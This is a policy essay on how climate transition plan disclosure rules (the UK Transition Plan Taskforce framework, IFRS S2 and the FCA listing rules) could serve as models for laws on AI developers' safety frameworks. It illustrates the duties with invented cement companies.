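# Climate transition plan disclosure as a model for laws on AI safety frameworks

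## How a company's own plan becomes a legal disclosure

A climate transition plan describes a company's targets, actions and resources for moving to a lower-carbon economy. A safety framework describes how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. In both cases, the company that has to publish the document also chooses the targets, thresholds and measures in it. Several governments have turned such plans into legal disclosures by listing topics that every company must cover, whatever it decides to do about them.

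Rules about companies' own plans appeared first in climate policy. Four instruments show the range of these rules: the Transition Plan Taskforce framework, a British template; IFRS S2, an international reporting standard; ESRS E1, its European Union counterpart; and Article 22 of the EU's due-diligence directive, which would have required large companies to carry out their plans, but the EU deleted it in February 2026. California's SB 53, a statute covering the largest AI developers, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now use a similar design.

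### Where the two documents came from

The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a balance between the greenhouse gases that people emit and those that natural or engineered sinks remove. This balance became known as net zero, and thousands of companies, cities and financiers adopted it as a goal. Such a pledge is easy to make. *Integrity Matters* (2022), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group, found that a third of the world's largest listed businesses had made a net-zero commitment, but only half of those showed how it fitted their corporate strategy. The group thought that some had underestimated the task and that some "may never have intended to achieve their stated goals".

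The Expert Group's remedy was a transition plan. Suppose an invented company, Calder Cement, has three kilns and emits four million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Its chief executive announces net zero by 2050. To turn the announcement into a transition plan, Calder has to set a nearer target (say, a 30% cut by 2035), name the kiln that it will fit with carbon-capture equipment, state the cost of the work (£400 million), and disclose that the plan depends on a pipeline the government has promised but not yet built. The group wanted all this and more from real companies, including an account of their lobbying, a link between targets and executive pay, a progress report every year and a new plan every five years. An outsider could then use Calder's plan to tell in 2030 whether the company is behind, instead of waiting until 2050 to see whether it kept its pledge.

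The group also doubted that companies would do this voluntarily, and asked regulators to set rules for pledges and plans, starting with the biggest emitters. Its follow-up two years later gave little reason to change that view. ThePrint reported in November 2024 that pledges among major corporations had risen 23% since June 2023, but that only a fraction met high standards for alignment with 1.5°C.

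AI developers went through the same stages much faster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a detailed policy before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Meanwhile, governments were collecting promises from developers. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

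At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies then promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, testing how close its models are to them, and explaining how it will keep the models below them. A threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. If no safeguard can keep a model below the thresholds, the company commits not to develop or deploy it.

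Amazon, for example, signed the commitments in Seoul and then published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which METR now includes in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published. By March 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in its next edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At least eight signatories therefore had no published framework a month after the French summit. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had led a scientific report for the Seoul meeting, had welcomed the commitments in a comment carried by Tech Monitor, and added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

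### Five duties, from weak to strong

A legislator who wants more than a promise can choose among duties of very different weight. The UK government's *Transition plan requirements* (2025), a consultation on whether to make transition plans compulsory, separates designing a plan, disclosing it, aligning it with a climate goal and implementing it, and treats the options as building blocks that a law could combine. The environmental law charity ClientEarth, in *Corporate transition plans and legal liability* (2025), describes a spectrum that runs from disclosure alone to a duty to adopt and implement a plan aligned with 1.5°C. In order of strength, and with Calder Cement on the receiving end, the duties are these:

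1. Disclose a plan if there is one. Calder's board has approved the kiln project, so the company must describe it to investors, along with the assumptions behind it and its dependence on the pipeline. Had the board never drawn up a plan, Calder would have no plan to describe and would break no rule.
2. Comply or explain. Calder must either make the disclosure or say publicly why it has not. "We are waiting for the government to settle the pipeline's route" may well be enough. Silence breaks the rule.
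3. Adopt a plan. Under an adoption duty Calder can no longer explain its way out of having one. It still picks the contents, and a plan to cut emissions by 5% by 2040 would satisfy the law.
4. Carry the plan out. Suppose that cement prices fall in 2031 and the board cancels the new kiln. Under the three weaker duties Calder can change course, so long as it reports what the rules ask it to report. Under an implementation duty it has broken the law, unless the law asks only for best efforts and Calder can show that it made them.
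5. Meet an external benchmark, which is a standard of adequacy that the company does not set, such as compatibility with 1.5°C of warming. The 5% plan now fails, however faithfully Calder carries it out.

A company can escape the weakest duty by not planning. IFRS S2, which imposes this kind of duty, closes part of the loophole. The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosing information about an entity’s climate-related transition, including information about transition plans* (2025) explains that a company with a climate goal but no formal plan must still give investors material information on how it intends to reach the goal. Calder could not announce a goal of net zero by 2050 and then use the lack of a formal plan as a reason to say nothing about its kilns. A company with neither a goal nor a plan has less to report, but it must still disclose its climate risks.

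The larger step is from requiring a company to adopt a plan to requiring it to carry the plan out, because the law then governs what the company does as well as what it publishes. In its consultation, the UK government asked separately whether to oblige companies to take further actions consistent with their disclosures, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. ClientEarth points out that such a duty would create new grounds for liability, on top of any liability for misleading statements.

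An implementation duty also changes what a sensible company will write in its plan. If Calder must do whatever the plan says, its lawyers will advise it to promise less, and the 30% target may shrink to 10%. This is the best argument for adding a benchmark, because a company gains nothing by promising less than a required minimum. But someone then has to work out what 1.5°C means for one cement maker. ClientEarth lists several possible reference points, including scenarios from the UN's climate science panel and the International Energy Agency, global emission pathways and national climate commitments. These could give Calder different targets.

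A law can also include a benchmark in one of the less demanding duties. The IFRS Foundation notes that a country could add to IFRS S2 a requirement that companies disclose how their emission targets will enable the world to limit warming to 1.5°C. Calder would then have to publicly compare its 30% cut with the benchmark, but would not have to meet the benchmark. The order of the five duties indicates how much each demands by itself, but actual laws combine them.

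### What a company has to report, and who vouches for it

Even a strict disclosure law requires only material information, meaning information that matters enough to its intended readers. Under the international standards, those readers are investors, lenders and other creditors, and the IFRS Foundation defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence their decisions. A £400 million kiln plainly qualifies. The dust that Calder's quarry drops on the next village may not, unless it leads to fines or lost permits. The EU's standards add a second test, the company's own effect on people and the environment, which covers the dust. What a company must disclose therefore depends heavily on which readers the lawmaker has in mind. Choosing those readers is harder for a safety framework, because most of the people a misused model might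 injure are not the developer's creditors.

Most climate targets count emissions in three groups, called scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, which for Calder are the kilns, at 3.2 million of its four million tonnes. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys, another 0.3 million tonnes. Scope 3 covers everything else along the value chain, from suppliers' trucks to customers' building sites, and makes up the remaining half million. At a bank or an oil company, Scope 3 can far exceed the other two. The UN High-Level Expert Group insisted that a net-zero target include all three, and regulators have found Scope 3 the hardest to enforce. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator, conceded that listed companies still struggle to get good Scope 3 data because they must collect it from third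 parties, in a passage quoted in ESG Today's *UK’s FCA Proposes IFRS-Aligned Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Companies Beginning 2027*.

Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether reported information meets stated criteria. It works well for past figures, because a practitioner can check Calder's fuel invoices against last year's Scope 1 figure and find a mistake. Nobody can certify that emissions will be 30% lower in 2035. For a plan, a practitioner can only test the arithmetic, check whether the company has stated its assumptions, and judge whether they are reasonable. The Expert Group wanted assurance on pledges and progress reports, but it also called for a review of whether the two main international assurance standards were suitable. Under the FCA's January 2026 proposal, as Simmons & Simmons' *Listed issuers* describes it, a company would state only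 whether it had obtained assurance and, if so, from whom.

### A standard binds nobody until a law adopts it

The International Sustainability Standards Board, which wrote IFRS S2, belongs to a private foundation and has no power over any company, though companies often speak of "complying with IFRS S2" as though it were a statute. According to S&P Global, the board's standards take effect for corporate reporting only where jurisdictions adopt them. Jurisdictions do this in several ways. The IFRS Foundation's *Jurisdictional Readiness Assessment Guide* (2026) counts a country as using the standards if it chooses to "adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" them, so two countries can both count as using the standards while placing quite different duties on the same company.

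In Britain, turning IFRS S2 into a rule for listed companies took three bodies and more than three years. The board issued the standard in June 2023, and the government published a British version for voluntary use in February 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *Update on UK government process to finalise UK Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026) acknowledges that the FCA, which makes and enforces the Listing Rules, has the power to bind listed companies. The FCA had proposed in January 2026 to make most of the climate disclosures mandatory. Its final rules, *PS26/19* (2026), came out on 30 September and put the entire set on a comply-or-explain basis, for accounting periods that start on or after 1 January 2027. The final rules were weaker than the proposal, but the standard had not changed, so a reader who looked only at its list of topics would have missed the difference.

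### Four questions for every case

These regimes can be compared by asking who writes the content, who sets the structure, who checks the disclosure, and what happens after a breach.

The company always decides the content of its plan to some degree. An external benchmark narrows its freedom, but a bare list of topics hardly does. Structure has been easier to settle, at least for climate plans. *Decoding corporate climate transition plans* (2025) compared 14 transition-plan frameworks and reduced their more than 1,400 separate disclosure requests to 13 components. It found strong convergence on the core components, even though the frameworks share no single definition of a plan.

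Voluntary schemes have been weakest at checking their members' progress. The UN High-Level Expert Group found that many net-zero initiatives tracked this progress imperfectly and that few had a clear way to remove a member who failed. A law can assign the checking to an assurance provider, a regulator or the courts, or leave it to anyone who reads the document.

A company can publish something false or fail to do what it published, and most disclosure law deals only with falsehood. Much of a transition plan is forward-looking and can prove wrong without having been dishonest. Under English law, according to ClientEarth, a listed company is liable to investors for statements in its reports only if its directors knew that a statement was untrue or misleading, or were reckless about it. An honest belief is a defence, however unreasonable. The investor must also have relied on the published information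 and lost money. If Calder promises a new kiln by 2033 and the pipeline never arrives, investors have no claim. If the board had already shelved the kiln when it approved the report, an investor may have a case. The test does little to help anyone who wants the kiln built. ClientEarth campaigns for stronger plan rules and has sued over climate strategy, so it has an interest in calming companies' fears of liability. Even so, its account of the test is hard to reconcile with the idea that honestly missing a target could ruin a company.

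The questions can also be applied to the Seoul commitments, which have no law behind them. Each developer writes its own thresholds, within a structure set out in eight numbered paragraphs. On checking, a signatory need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework. The text provides for no penalty, and a signatory that never published a framework did not break any law by failing to do so.

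## The UK Transition Plan Taskforce framework and the mandate that has not come

At the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow in November 2021, the UK government promised to make large companies and financial institutions publish transition plans (BusinessGreen, *'Now is the time to deliver'*, 2026). It also announced the Transition Plan Taskforce, which would work out what a good plan should contain. The Taskforce finished its detailed framework in October 2023, but no law yet requires British companies to use it.

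The Treasury asked the taskforce for a gold standard, and the template it produced is a long list of disclosures. Some of the companies that might one day have to use the template helped to write it. Aviva, NatWest, Unilever and the London Stock Exchange Group were all members of the taskforce, according to CGFI's *Transition Plan Taskforce delivers 'gold standard' framework for companies and financial institutions* (2023).

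### Five elements and nineteen headings

The Transition Plan Taskforce's *The TPT Disclosure Framework* (2023) has three layers, with three principles at the top, five elements below them and 19 sub-elements at the bottom. HSF Kramer's *UK Transition Plan Taskforce publishes final disclosure framework* (2023) describes the principles as ambition (the company's high-level aims), action (the short-, medium- and long-term steps towards them) and accountability (the governance that keeps the steps on course).

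| Principle | Element | Sub-elements |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Foundations | Strategic ambition; business model and value chain; key assumptions and external factors |
| Action | Implementation strategy | Business operations; products and services; policies and conditions; financial planning |
| Action | Engagement strategy | Value chain; industry; government, public sector, communities and civil society |
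| Accountability | Metrics and targets | Governance, engagement, business and operational metrics; financial metrics; greenhouse gas metrics; carbon credits |
| Accountability | Governance | Board oversight and reporting; management roles; culture; incentives and pay; skills and training |

Each element of the framework opens with "An entity shall disclose", according to the summary in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Transition plan requirements consultation* (2025), but this binds only companies that choose to follow the framework. Some of the requirements are also less demanding than they look. For example, a company must set out "whether and how" it pursues its aims in a way that avoids harming other people and safeguards the natural environment. It could fully meet this requirement by saying that it does not, though that would be embarrassing. The framework also applies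 the same investor-focused materiality test as the international standards.

The Taskforce recommended that companies publish a separate plan at least every three years and report on it in their annual reports. The separate plan can go into more detail and cover matters important to readers other than investors. To help companies write it, the Taskforce issued guidance for particular sectors and a summary of ways to cut emissions in 40 of them, which IAS Plus' *Transition plan Taskforce publishes its finalised Disclosure Framework and supporting guidance* lists among the supporting documents.

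### What the headings reveal about one cement maker

Tarrant Cement, an invented company bigger than Calder, emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (10 Mt CO2e) a year. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Tarrant announces that it will emit 7 Mt in 2030. If it does so in a press release, readers learn only that it plans a 30% cut.

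The number comes from three measures. Tarrant will save 1.2 Mt by replacing some of its clinker, the burnt limestone responsible for most of cement's emissions, with other materials. It will save another 0.8 Mt by switching fuels in its kilns and 1.0 Mt by capturing carbon dioxide at its largest works. The captured gas can only be taken away through a public pipeline that nobody has built.

Under *key assumptions and external factors*, Tarrant has to disclose what its plan depends on. It writes that it expects the pipeline to open by 2029, with room for 1 Mt of its gas a year. Any reader can then work out that without the pipeline, Tarrant will emit 8 Mt in 2030, a cut of 20% instead of 30%. A third of the promised reduction therefore depends on a decision that Tarrant does not make.

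Under *Financial planning*, a company must disclose what its actions imply for its financial position, performance and cash flows. Suppose the three measures cost £600 million, including £450 million for the capture plant. Three-quarters of the spending then depends on the pipeline, although only a third of the tonnes do. An investor will want to know whether Tarrant plans to order the plant before the pipeline is laid.

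The three *engagement* headings cover Tarrant's dealings with suppliers and customers, with its industry, and with governments and communities. Here Tarrant could explain what it is doing to help get the pipeline built, such as making a joint offer with a nearby refinery to fill it or asking ministers to decide on the route by 2027. If a company's plan depends on a pipeline and it reports no effort to get one, it may not expect the pipeline to be built.

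*Carbon credits* are certificates, each representing a tonne of emissions that somebody has avoided or removed elsewhere. If the pipeline is late, Tarrant could buy a million of them and still announce that it had reached 7 Mt, net. Because credits have their own heading, separate from greenhouse gas emissions, a reader would see 8 Mt of emissions and 1 Mt of credits, and could decide whether that is equivalent to emitting 7 Mt.

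The heading on *incentives* covers pay. If the chief executive's bonus depends on the net figure, he or she can earn it by having the company buy credits. If it depends only on the two measures that Tarrant controls, the chief executive can collect it even in a year when the company misses its public target. That may be fair, since no executive can build a public pipeline alone, but shareholders would probably like to know which measures the bonus depends on.

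None of this makes Tarrant's plan any better, and a plan to reach 9.5 Mt would fit under the same 19 headings. The headings are also useful only if the company gives specific answers. "Our target depends on supportive public policy" arguably satisfies the heading on external factors, but it leaves out the pipeline. Someone has to send such an answer back and ask for a more specific one, and a voluntary framework doesn't make anyone responsible for doing that.

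### Four ways to make it law

The promised mandate changed several times before the government consulted on it. The Glasgow version was a duty to publish. By October 2023, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Transition Plan Taskforce* was describing a weaker version, in which the UK's largest companies would disclose their plans "if they have them". Labour's 2024 manifesto went much further, committing a Labour government to making financial institutions and the 100 largest listed companies "develop and implement credible transition plans that align with the 1.5°C goal". This commitment combined a duty to adopt a plan, a duty to implement it and an external benchmark.

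In June 2025 the new government asked how to do this and whether to do all of it. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, argued in the foreword that plans would attract private money. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero cited an estimate that Britain needs £130 billion of investment in the transition each year to 2050, more than double the 2024 level. It also had some evidence that voluntary planning was common but incomplete. More than 70% of the 100 largest listed companies were doing some planning in 2023. But of the almost 1,800 listed British organisations that disclosed plans through CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, 88% reported on fewer than 15 of its 21 indicators of a credible plan.

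The mildest option was a form of comply or explain for companies with neither a published plan nor equivalent information in their annual reports. Tarrant has a plan, so this option would change nothing for it. The department conceded that disclosures might be inconsistent under this option, because companies could decline to plan and those that did plan would not all disclose the same amount.

A second option was to require companies to develop a plan and disclose it in the annual report, and perhaps in a separate document as well. The department worried that if both documents contained only what is material to investors, the second might largely repeat the first. It asked whether a separate plan should also cover the company's effects on the outside world, which would add information not in the annual report. At the same time, the department was trying to cut the administrative cost of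 regulation by a quarter.

The third possibility was a duty to implement, which the department would have limited to the parts of a plan under the company's "operational control". For Tarrant, that plainly covers the new materials and the new fuel, or 2.0 Mt of the 3.0 Mt. The capture plant is harder to classify, because Tarrant could build it but there would be little point without the pipeline. The department wanted the duty to have legal force but did not want to punish companies that had made their best efforts.

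This limit seems sensible, but it changes the purpose of the heading on external factors. Tarrant's admission that it needs a pipeline is useful to readers and slightly awkward for the company under a disclosure duty. Under an implementation duty, the same admission protects Tarrant, because nobody can hold it to emissions cuts that depend on someone else. Its lawyers would then have good reason to find as many dependencies as they could, such as builders accepting the new materials or a supplier providing the new fuel.

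The fourth possibility was alignment with net zero by 2050, including interim targets consistent with 1.5°C. The department set out three versions. In the mildest, companies would only disclose how well aligned they were. In the middle one, they would have to write an aligned plan and make best or reasonable efforts to deliver it. In the strictest, they would have to carry out the plan. The mildest version has a precedent in British law. Since October 2022, trustees of larger occupational pension schemes have had to disclose how far their investments align with the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal.

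For an industrial company the benchmark is harder to set. Countries agreed in Glasgow that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to 45% below 2010 levels by 2030. Tarrant's 30% cut looks inadequate next to that, but it is measured from today's emissions, in an industry where carbon dioxide comes out of the limestone itself. The department acknowledged that such sectors face particular difficulties and asked which methods could set fair targets for them, but did not propose one.

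The government also did not ask for views on enforcement. It deferred accountability mechanisms and the treatment of commercially sensitive information to a later consultation, to be held after it had chosen its general approach. When companies were asked whether they would accept a duty to carry out their plans, they therefore did not know who would enforce it or what the penalty would be, and they very likely answered cautiously.

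### What supporters and opponents wanted

The International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), which represents financial firms in the City of London, did not oppose disclosure in its response to the government. It wanted companies to stay free to choose their own pathways and targets. It was concerned about the legal implications of a duty to implement the plans, and asked the government to clarify the liability of companies and their directors. It also wanted a phased start, with larger listed companies first and financial institutions later.

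*CE response to transition plan requirements consultation* (2025), from the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, took the opposite view of targets. It argued that an "ambition neutral" rule, which lets each company choose its own level of ambition, would not deliver the benefits the government hoped for, such as helping regulators understand systemic risks. It also argued that a well-prepared plan can lower a company's legal risk by helping the company comply with existing disclosure rules, helping directors show that they are doing their duty, and making accusations of greenwashing less likely to succeed.

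The two sides are mostly discussing different legal risks, so both can be right. ClientEarth's argument is about preparing and disclosing a plan, while IRSG's is about being forced to carry one out. Tarrant's careful paragraph about the pipeline is a good defence against a claim that Tarrant misled investors, but it would be little help if the law required Tarrant to cut fuel emissions by 0.8 Mt and it failed to do so.

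IRSG and ClientEarth do disagree about ambition. If companies choose their own targets, as IRSG wanted, the law can make Tarrant disclose that a third of its 30% target depends on a pipeline, but it cannot make Tarrant aim for 40%. ClientEarth is right that this falls well short of what the manifesto promised. But the approach ClientEarth prefers needs a benchmark for each industry, and the consultation has not produced one.

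There was some common ground between them. UKSIF, an association of sustainable investors, supports a "pathway approach" to mandatory plan disclosure. When the financial regulator asked a narrower question in early 2026, IRSG backed a rule requiring listed companies to say whether they have published a plan and, if not, why not. It added that most of its members had also held this position in the earlier government consultation. A minister could therefore have introduced a modest rule with the City's support.

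### The regulator's proposal and what was left of it

The FCA's rules for listed companies still followed the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body that disbanded in 2023. The regulator wanted to move them to UK SRS S2, the British version of IFRS S2. The FCA's *CP26/5* (2026), the January proposal for mandatory climate disclosures, argued that companies had improved enough since 2021 to no longer need the option of explaining why they had not complied.

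The FCA was more timid on transition plans. Since the government had not decided what to do, the FCA considered it inappropriate to require listed companies to have one. It proposed to replace its existing guidance on plans, which did not set out what a plan should cover, with a required statement in the annual report. A company would say where to find its plan or explain why it had not published one. The FCA would also suggest that companies use the guidance that the IFRS Foundation had built on the Taskforce's materials after taking them over in 2024.

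The final rules kept some parts of this proposal and weakened others.

| | Old rules | January proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate disclosures other than Scope 3 | TCFD, comply or explain | UK SRS S2, mandatory | UK SRS S2, comply or explain |
| Scope 3 emissions | TCFD, comply or explain | UK SRS S2, comply or explain, with an optional one-year delay | As proposed |
| Other sustainability risks | No specific rule | Comply or explain, with an optional two-year delay | As proposed |
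| Timeframe for filling gaps in climate disclosures | Required | Required for Scope 3 | Not required |
| Transition plan | Guidance only | Statement of whether, where or why not | Statement of whether the company has published one |

The change in the first row got the most attention. *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies* (Seers, 2026, for Reuters) reported that firms had raised concerns about cost and competitiveness. Respondents had questioned whether a mandatory standard would be proportionate. At the time, the EU was weakening its own regime and the Trump administration had abandoned plans for American rules.

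Seers also reported that 92% of Britain's 350 largest listed companies complied with the TCFD framework in their 2025 annual reports, according to an FCA review. Defenders of the final rules can cite this as evidence that comply or explain works and that compulsion would gain little. But if so, a mandatory rule would also have cost most of those companies little, at least where the old and new standards overlap. In January the FCA had treated this kind of progress as a reason to go further. The figure also covers only the largest companies, and a report can comply with the framework and still be poor.

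The fourth row shows a smaller change that may matter more in practice. Under the old rules, a company that left something out had to say when it expected to be able to disclose it. The FCA wanted to keep that requirement for Scope 3. Its final *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) requires a summary of what is missing, the reasons, and any steps the company is taking or plans to take, but it does not require a date. A company can therefore give much the same explanation every year without missing a deadline.

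The final rules appear to keep the statement on transition plans. Whether a company has published a plan is still the last item on the list of things it must explain in its annual report. The FCA also added definitions of "climate-related transition plan" and of the IFRS guidance document to its glossary, which it would have had little need for otherwise. The item is separate from the comply-or-explain provisions, so a company must make the statement even if it explains rather than complies with all of those provisions.

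The rules do less to ensure that Tarrant discloses the details of the plan. Its annual report disclosures about the plan's assumptions and dependencies fall under UK SRS S2, and the January proposal would have made them compulsory. Under the final rules, Tarrant can tell investors that it has published a plan and explain why it has not made the S2 disclosures about it. The annual report could then omit the pipeline entirely. Investors would know that something was missing, because Tarrant would have to summarise the requirements it had not met. But they would have to look for the missing third of the cut in a separate document, and no rule prescribes how Tarrant writes that document.

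A company raising money from the public faces a somewhat firmer rule. Under new prospectus rules described in Mondaq's *UK sustainability disclosure key developments*, a company with material climate risks or opportunities must summarise its transition plan in the prospectus if it has published one and the plan is material. This rule too applies only to companies that have already published a plan, so a cautious finance director might decide not to publish one.

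### Where things stood in December 2026

More than a year after the consultation closed, the government had not legislated for any of its four options. Earlier in the year, UKSIF had written to the FCA that it looked forward to seeing the outcome "shortly". On 5 November 2026, BusinessGreen reported a public appeal to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to honour the promise made in Glasgow and require large companies and financial institutions to publish their transition plans.

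The FCA had consulted until late October on a technical note about applying "comply or explain" proportionately. It says that it will explain in the second half of 2027 how it plans to supervise the new rules, and that companies will first report under them in 2028, almost seven years after COP26. A listed company without a transition plan will be able to satisfy the rules by saying that it has none and, if the FCA kept January's wording in full, giving a reason.

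## IFRS S2: disclosing a plan only if there is one

IFRS S2, the international standard behind the British rules, also does not require companies to have a transition plan. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) wrote the standard to inform investors about climate risks and opportunities, and it treats a company's transition plan, if there is one, as something investors may want to know about.

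### The duties in the text

The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) defines a transition plan as the part of a company's strategy that lays out its "targets, actions or resources" for moving to a lower-carbon economy. Read literally, the "or" means that even a target with no funding would count. The definition also does not require the plan to be ambitious or even plausible.

A company must disclose information about any transition plan it has, including the plan's key assumptions and dependencies. An assumption is something the company expects to be true, such as a carbon price of £80 a tonne in 2030. A dependency is something the plan cannot work without. For example, Tarrant Cement, the invented company that intends to cut its emissions from 10 Mt to 7 Mt by 2030, depends on a pipeline that has not been built.

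Other paragraphs of the standard add duties on money, progress and targets. Suppose that by 2028 Tarrant has saved 0.7 Mt through new materials and fuels. Its report for that year might contain the following:

| Subject | What the company must disclose | Tarrant's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Any plan it has, with key assumptions and dependencies | The plan needs a pipeline by 2029 |
| Resources | How it pays, and will pay, for the work | £150 million committed; no funding yet for the £450 million capture plant |
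| Progress | Numbers and explanation on plans from earlier reports | 0.7 Mt saved out of a planned 3.0 Mt |
| Target | Its scope, base period, milestones and link to the latest climate agreement | An absolute cut of 30% by 2030 |
| Validation | Whether a third party has validated the target and the method | No |
| Revisions | Any change to the target, and the reason | None |
| Carbon credits | How far a net target relies on them, next to the gross target | 1 Mt of credits if the pipeline is late |

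Some of these duties require only a true answer. Tarrant can fully meet the duty on validation by answering "no". A "yes" would mean that an outside body, such as the Science Based Targets initiative, had checked the target against its own criteria. Investors would find that useful, but they could not infer from it whether Tarrant will build the capture plant.

The duties to report progress and revisions are more demanding, because a company must account for what it has already published. If Tarrant cancels the capture plant in 2029 and lowers its target to 20%, it has to report the new target and explain the change rather than just stop mentioning the plant.

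### Why a company with no plan breaches nothing

Suppose that a rival, Osgood Cement, has never set a climate target or written a plan. The standard covers "any climate-related transition plan the entity has" and the targets a company has set or must meet by law, so Osgood has nothing to disclose about either. It must still disclose its emissions and climate risks, where they are material, as well as what it is doing about those risks and how its business would cope in different climate scenarios. An investor might learn from these disclosures that Osgood is badly exposed to a rising carbon price and is doing little about it.

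Even a company with a plan can keep the document private. The IFRS Foundation notes that some companies write plans only for their own managers, and that the standard requires companies to disclose information about a plan but not to publish the plan itself.

Even without a formal plan, a company with a climate goal has to explain how it will reach that goal. But only a company with a formal plan is explicitly required to disclose key assumptions and dependencies. Tarrant might therefore be tempted to call its three measures a "strategy" and never adopt anything called a plan. It probably still couldn't hide the pipeline, since investors could hardly understand how Tarrant will reach 7 Mt without knowing about it. However, the duty to mention the pipeline would then come from a general requirement, which leaves Tarrant more room to argue against disclosing it.

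ClientEarth made a broader objection in its response to the British government. It argued that the UK version of the standard deals almost exclusively with how a company responds to its own climate risks and opportunities, and doesn't specifically require the company to plan for decarbonisation or explain its contribution to a wider transition. That is a fair description of a standard written for investors, but the omissions are a bigger problem for a government that hopes the standard will cut emissions.

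### What investors need to know, and what the test leaves out

The rules on materiality come from a companion standard, IFRS S1, which Hong Kong's accounting institute has reissued as *HKFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (HKICPA, 2024). Under it, a company may leave out any item that is not material, even if a standard lists that item as a minimum requirement. Tarrant may therefore leave out any row in its table that it judges would not influence investors.

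When the information concerns an uncertain future event, the company must weigh how likely the event is and how much it could affect cash flows. An unlikely event can still be material if the damage would be large enough. An event many years away is usually less likely to be material than a similar one expected soon. This is normal financial reasoning, but it works poorly for long-term climate promises. The measures that Tarrant would need in the 2040s to reach net zero are among the least certain parts of its strategy and the easiest to leave out of its disclosures.

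The test also leaves out harm that does not affect the company's finances. Suppose Tarrant has to pay £50 for every tonne it emits. If the pipeline is late, the extra million tonnes will cost it £50 million a year, which investors need to know. Without a carbon price, the same emissions would do the same damage to the climate but might cost Tarrant nothing. Tarrant could then argue that the delay is immaterial, although investors might disagree if they expect a carbon price later or care about the company's reputation.

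IFRS S1 contains one exemption for commercial secrets. According to the FRC, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors and accountants in Britain, companies had told the ISSB that they would be reluctant to disclose opportunities if this might make them less competitive. The exemption the board gave them is narrow. The HKICPA text allows a company to withhold information about an opportunity only if three conditions hold:

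- The information is not already public.
- Disclosing it could reasonably be expected to seriously damage the benefit the company hopes to gain.
- The company cannot find a way to disclose it, for example in aggregate, without that damage.

Tarrant might use the exemption for a new low-carbon cement it plans to launch before Osgood does. It would have to disclose that it had used the exemption, and reconsider every year whether the information still qualified. It could not use the exemption for the pipeline, because a company may never use it to withhold a risk. If investors could lose money because the pipeline is late, Tarrant has to tell them, even if the disclosure would help Osgood.

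### What the 2025 guidance added

In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation published guidance on transition plans, built on the British Taskforce's material. It is far more detailed than the single clause in IFRS S2. Dependencies might include workers' ability to carry out the changes, water supply, or a technology for removing emissions. Assumptions might concern government subsidies, borrowing costs, customer demand or how quickly the electricity grid decarbonises. The guidance also gives examples for particular industries. A mining company might disclose what it assumes about mines opening and closing.

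A company can comply with IFRS S2 without following this guidance. The foundation states that the document is not part of its standards and does not change their requirements, and the suggestions are mostly things a company "might determine that it is relevant" to disclose. The list could still make a vague answer harder to defend, since an investor can point to it and ask why the company never mentioned its water supply.

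The foundation also cut or adjusted the Taskforce's statements about how companies should prepare their plans, material specific to British policy, and disclosures aimed at readers other than investors. These changes make the guidance usable in more countries, but they also allow a company to follow all of it without following the Taskforce's advice on what makes a good plan.

A company that publishes a separate transition plan can refer to it in the annual report instead of repeating it, provided that readers can get both documents at the same time and on the same terms, and that the reference points to a precise part of the plan. That part then counts as part of the company's sustainability disclosures, and whoever approves the report takes responsibility for it.

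The IFRS Foundation will monitor what companies disclose and consider whether the application guidance in the standard itself needs improving, according to the German standard-setter DRSC (2025).

### From a standard to a law

Grant Thornton's *The IFRS Foundation has published guidance on disclosures about transition plans* (2025) gives a count of 36 jurisdictions as of 12 June 2025. The count comes from profiles the foundation published to show progress towards "adoption or other use" of the standards, so it is a poor guide to how many countries legally require companies to apply IFRS S2.

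In 2024 Australia's parliament amended the Corporations Act to require large companies to prepare an annual sustainability report that complies with AASB S2, the Australian version of the standard. The largest companies had to start with financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025, and two groups of smaller ones follow by July 2027. AASB S2 has the same wording on plans as IFRS S2, so an Australian Osgood would have to file a report but could still have no plan.

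### The fear of being sued over a forecast

Some companies worry that a detailed plan will give investors grounds to sue if its forecasts turn out wrong. *Opinion on Potential Liability for Climate-Related Transition Plan Disclosures* (2025), which ClientEarth commissioned from the London barristers at Erskine Chambers, lists three concerns that market participants had raised. A target that is acceptable today may later look inadequate, better data may expose errors in old figures, and a plan may depend on a policy or infrastructure that never arrives.

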